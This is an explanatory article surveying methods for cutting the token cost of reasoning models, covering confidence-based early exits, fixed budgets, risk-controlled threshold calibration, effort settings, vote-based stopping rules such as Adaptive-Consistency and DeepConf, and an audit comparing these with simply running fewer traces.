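A rule that stops reasoning based on the model's confidence at a single step can end on a wrong answer that the model would have corrected. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) tested such rules on competition mathematics, including AIME, and found 44% accuracy, compared with 55% for full traces. The paper's own method, TRACE, uses several recent steps to decide when to stop, combining how well the trial answers agree with how confidence changes over those steps.

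Some early wrong answers would stay wrong with more reasoning, so stopping early on those questions saves tokens without losing accuracy. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) took unfinished Qwen3 traces that led to a wrong answer and let the model continue. After a long continuation it was right in 27% to 38% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% when it had to answer immediately. In 36% to 56% of cases it kept its original wrong answer.

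Dong and colleagues therefore count only the questions that the full trace gets right and the early exit gets wrong. They call these questions' share of the total the lost-correct risk. This share is the most that accuracy can fall. The actual drop can be smaller, because an early exit sometimes keeps a right answer that the model would later have abandoned.

### Is a fixed budget just as good?

The simplest way to save tokens is to cut every trace at the same length. Dong and colleagues compared this with exit rules on four open reasoning models and five benchmarks, in 15 combinations. Every method had to pass a statistical test that its lost-correct risk was at most 5%. These are the average savings:

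| Method | Tokens saved |
|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 20.5% |
| Exit on repeated answers | 12.2% |
| Choice among four single-signal exits | 12.5% |
| Learned rule | 22.7% |

The four signals are confidence in the trial answer, its entropy, a jump in confidence, and repeated answers. Choosing among them saved less than a fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. Dong and colleagues explain that each signal sometimes indicates confidence in a wrong answer, so a 5% limit on losses requires a strict threshold that stops few traces. A fixed budget instead shortens every long trace.

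This comparison somewhat disadvantages the single signals, because choosing among four rules requires each to pass a stricter test. The study also uses its own versions of the published methods, with the same 14 checkpoints for all of them. Its entropy rule, for example, depends on the level of the entropy, while EAT depends on whether the entropy has stopped changing. These results don't refute the finding reported by Wang, McInerney and colleagues that EAT uses tokens more efficiently than a fixed budget.

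The learned rule is a logistic regression on eight features, including the confidence of the trial answer, how often it has repeated, and how many tokens the model has used. It is trained to predict whether stopping is safe, meaning that the trial answer is right or the full trace would be wrong anyway. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the two Qwen3 models, it saved 10 to 17 percentage points more of the tokens than the fixed budget did. But on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, saving 51% of the tokens lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 93.9%.

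On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved 4 to 14 points more than the learned rule. The models got 18% to 41% of those questions wrong even with full traces, and a fixed budget can cut all of those wrong traces short without losing a right answer. The learned rule is designed to detect when the model has finished, which helps little on questions the model can't answer.

Trial answers can also cost more than they save. Suppose the system checks Qwen's trace about Allen's age at six checkpoints and stops at 768 tokens. It generates 796 tokens, including the trial answers. If the service charges a quarter of the output price for re-sending the question and trace at each check and restart, this adds the equivalent of about 970 output tokens for a 50-token question. The total is 1,766, compared with 1,065 for the full trace and its answer. At that price, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints beat the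 fixed budget in none of the 15 combinations. On most commercial services, users can't see or resume the raw trace, so only the provider could run such a rule.

Training a model to think less can save more tokens than stopping it with an exit rule. AdaptThink-7B, a fine-tuned version of one of the tested models, used 56% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy, while the best exit rule on the original model saved 25%. On MMLU-Pro, though, AdaptThink got wrong 9.5% of the questions that the original model had got right, and its training does not limit that share.

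### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold of 0.9 on some confidence score doesn't tell an operator how many mistakes to expect. Risk control starts from the acceptable error rate and works backwards to a threshold. Dong and colleagues use a procedure called Learn-then-Test. They run each candidate rule on $n$ questions with known answers and count the questions it loses, $k$. If the true risk were as high as the limit $\alpha$, the probability of seeing so few losses would be

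$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

A rule passes if this probability is at most 0.05. The procedure tests thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive and stops at the first failure, which keeps the overall chance of approving an unsafe threshold below 5%. It then picks the passing rule that uses the least compute.

With a 5% limit on losses, a rule that loses no questions needs at least 59 test questions to pass, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. With 100 questions, a rule can lose at most one and still pass. Small test sets therefore lead to cautious thresholds and small savings.

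Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, add a second threshold for giving up. The usual upper threshold stops the model when it is confident. The lower one stops it when its confidence is too low for the number of tokens it has used. If $\omega$ is the number of tokens so far and $B$ the maximum, the lower threshold is

$$\lambda_-=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega-sB)}}$$

where $l$ and $u$ are its lowest and highest values, $s$ sets when it rises and $c$ how steeply. With $l=0$, $u=0.9$, $s=0.5$, $c=0.001$ and a maximum of 10,000 tokens, the model needs a confidence of only 0.04 to continue at 2,000 tokens, but 0.45 at 5,000. If its confidence stays at 0.3, it gives up somewhere in between.

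The lower threshold helps most on hard questions. When three quarters of the questions were beyond the model, the upper threshold alone saved few tokens because confidence in most traces never reached it. Adding the lower threshold used fewer tokens with similar accuracy. When three quarters of the questions were solvable, adding it had little benefit.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues also set thresholds on 50 questions and measured the error rate on others, repeating this 40 times. The error rate often exceeded the target unless they applied a statistical correction for the small sample, which kept it below. Their guarantee relies on some assumptions, including that the risk moves in only one direction as the threshold increases.

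*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) runs one trace within a strict token limit and either submits the answer or withholds it. It bounds the expected share of all questions that get a wrong submission, not the error rate among submitted answers. If the bound is 5% of all questions and the system answers only 20% of them, a quarter of its answers could be wrong. The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the share of wrong submissions can exceed it with an unlucky set.

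All of these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues tested 44 pairs of benchmarks, moving rules from one to the other without adjusting them. Both the fixed budget and the learned rule exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18 pairs, and in the worst case a fixed budget lost 51% of the questions. Most failures came from moving to a benchmark with longer traces. For example, with Qwen3-8B, a budget set on GSM8K lost 23% of the questions on MATH-500. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average risk back below 5% in every pair.

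Wang, Suresh and colleagues found that their corrected thresholds still worked when transferred between AIME and GPQA Diamond. A cautious threshold has a safety margin that can be enough to cover a change of task, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

### Do shorter traces reach the answer sooner?

An operator can also use an effort setting or a prompt to request less thinking before the model starts. The resulting traces may be shorter because the model reaches its answer sooner, or only because it stops sooner. Carlon and colleagues distinguished these explanations by comparing runs on the same question after the same number of tokens.

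For gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, completed traces at low or medium effort gave answers that were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than high-effort traces cut at the same length. In a comparison at a fixed 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions on which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Pairs in which both runs were still thinking contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points. So lower effort mostly makes these models commit to an answer earlier, and there is little sign that it makes them reason faster. High-effort runs can still be more accurate when they are allowed to finish.

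The model gave the correct option a probability below 0.0001 in 21% to 36% of the completed traces, compared with at most 12% of the high-effort traces cut at the same length. A model that finishes early is more often right, but when it is wrong it can give the right answer almost no probability, and a threshold on answer probability can't catch such mistakes.

Telling Qwen3-14B its token limit shortened its traces by 12% to 17% but didn't consistently improve accuracy at equal length. The size of the limit had little effect on trace length. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Asking for concise reasoning and an early usable answer worked better. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, with a gain of 2.7 points even when neither run had finished. By 2,048 tokens, the gain was too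 small to distinguish from chance.

### Stopping when the vote looks settled

With several traces, a system can stop sampling once more votes are unlikely to change the winner. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues proposed Adaptive-Consistency for this in 2023. Let $v_1$ be the votes for the leading answer and $v_2$ the votes for the runner-up. If every split $p$ between the two is equally likely beforehand, then $p$ has a Beta distribution after the votes, and the probability that the leader is the model's true favorite is

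$$\Pr(p>\tfrac12\mid v_1,v_2)=\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1}p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1}p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}$$

Three matching answers give $1-0.5^4=0.9375$ and four give $1-0.5^5=0.969$, so with a threshold of 0.95, sampling stops after four. If the limit is 40 traces of 10,000 tokens each, stopping there uses 40,000 tokens instead of 400,000.

The 0.969 is an average over all possible splits, and it is lower when the split is close. If a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, the first four traces all end in A with probability 0.130 and all end in B with probability 0.026. One in six stops at four traces therefore returns the less common answer.

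Checking after every vote adds to the risk, because the rule gets many chances to stop on a lucky streak. A stricter sequential test takes this into account. After $n=v_1+v_2$ votes, it computes

$$E_n=\frac{2^n\,v_1!\,v_2!}{(n+1)!}$$

which compares how well an unknown split and an even split explain the votes. If the split really is even, $E_n$ has an expected value of 1 at every step, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. Stopping at 20 therefore keeps the chance of certifying the less common of two answers below 5%, however often the system checks. This takes about twice as many votes:

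| Votes for the runner-up | Leader's votes needed, Beta rule at 0.95 | Leader's votes needed, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 |

If each trace is 10,000 tokens long, the stricter test uses at least 40,000 more tokens per question. That may not be worth it, because confusing two nearly tied answers is often not the main source of error.

Both rules estimate which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is correct. The correct answer to the greatest common divisor question is 21, but if a model answers 1 in nine of ten traces, the first four traces all give 1 about 66% of the time. The Beta rule then stops, having correctly identified the majority answer even though it is wrong. More votes or a stricter test would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. When every trace repeats the same error, sampling also stops as early as possible,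 so these errors get the least computation.

### DeepConf's online procedure

DeepConf, whose offline filtering keeps only the most confident traces, also has an online version that stops both traces and sampling. Fu and colleagues run it separately for each question:

1. The model completes 16 warm-up traces. The system scores each by its lowest-window confidence.
2. It sets a threshold that would keep the top 10% of these traces (the strict version) or the top 90% (the cautious version).
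3. The model starts new traces. If token confidence averaged over the latest window falls below the threshold, the system ends the trace, and it gets no vote.
4. After each trace, the system takes a vote weighted by confidence. It stops sampling when the leading answer has 95% of the weight, or after 512 traces.

These are averages over the same four competition mathematics sets as in the offline tests. The savings are relative to a plain vote over 512 complete traces.

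| Model | Plain vote: accuracy | Cautious: accuracy | Tokens saved | Strict: accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 83.0% | 82.9% | 40% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% | 80.9% | 35% | 81.7% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.6% | 92.7% | 43% | 92.6% | 79% |

These are large savings with no loss of average accuracy, but much of the reduction comes from the consensus stop in step 4. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, a plain vote used 200 million tokens. Under the cautious version, ending weak traces reduced this only to 194 million, and adding the consensus stop reduced it to 88 million. Under the strict version, the same two steps reduced it to 140 million and then to 66 million. A consensus stop works much like Adaptive-Consistency and would also save tokens in a plain vote.

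The savings also depend on a large budget. The warm-up uses 3% of a 512-trace budget but half of a 32-trace budget. With 32 traces, the consensus stop saved only 15% to 22% on the same problems.

### The audit

A fair test of ending weak traces is to compare it with running fewer traces for the same number of tokens. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* does this by replaying the stopping rules on the finished traces from its small model, 16 per problem. Four traces serve as the warm-up, and a detector watches the other twelve. One detector is DeepConf's moving average. Another is CUSUM, a standard method for noticing a lasting drop in a noisy signal. If $z_t$ is the token confidence at position $t$, measured in standard deviations above the warm-up average, CUSUM tracks

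$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}-z_t-\kappa)$$

and ends the trace when $S_t$ exceeds a set level. With $\kappa=0.5$, every token that is one standard deviation below average adds 0.5, and a run of confident tokens brings the sum back to zero.

Neither detector (CUSUM or DeepConf's window) beat running fewer traces. On MATH500, a vote over all 16 traces was right 92.0% of the time. With half the compute, running fewer traces gave 90.0% and the better detector gave 88.4%. With 70% of the compute, running fewer traces gave 90.8%, CUSUM 89.4% and DeepConf's window 88.7%. On GSM8K, these methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using between 40% and 70% of the compute. Cutting every trace at a fixed length did far worse on both benchmarks, because it removed long traces that would have voted for the right answer.

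The gap on MATH500 at half the compute is about three problems out of 200, which is weak evidence that the detectors are worse. The set-up also puts the detectors at a disadvantage, because the four warm-up traces use about a quarter of the compute of a full run, leaving only half of a 50% compute budget for everything else. A filter could also gain almost nothing on MATH500, because only 92.5% of the problems had a correct answer among their 16 traces, barely more than the vote got right.

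On GSM8K, however, a detector that recognized bad traces could have helped, because at least one trace was right on 98.0% of the problems and the vote was right on 91.0%. But most finished GSM8K traces were shorter than DeepConf's window, so its rule had little chance to stop them early.

Fu and colleagues used larger models, harder problems and up to 512 traces, so the audit's result may not apply to their setting. They report that DeepConf matched the accuracy of plain voting on DeepSeek-8B with 48% to 63% fewer tokens. This comparison is closer to the audit's test, but it included the consensus stop, which the audit left out, and DeepSeek-8B is the model that gained most from offline filtering. For a small model with a budget of around 16 traces, running fewer traces is simpler than ending weak ones early and worked at least as well. With hundreds of traces from a large model, stopping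 at consensus clearly saves tokens, but the benefit of also ending weak traces varies a lot between models.
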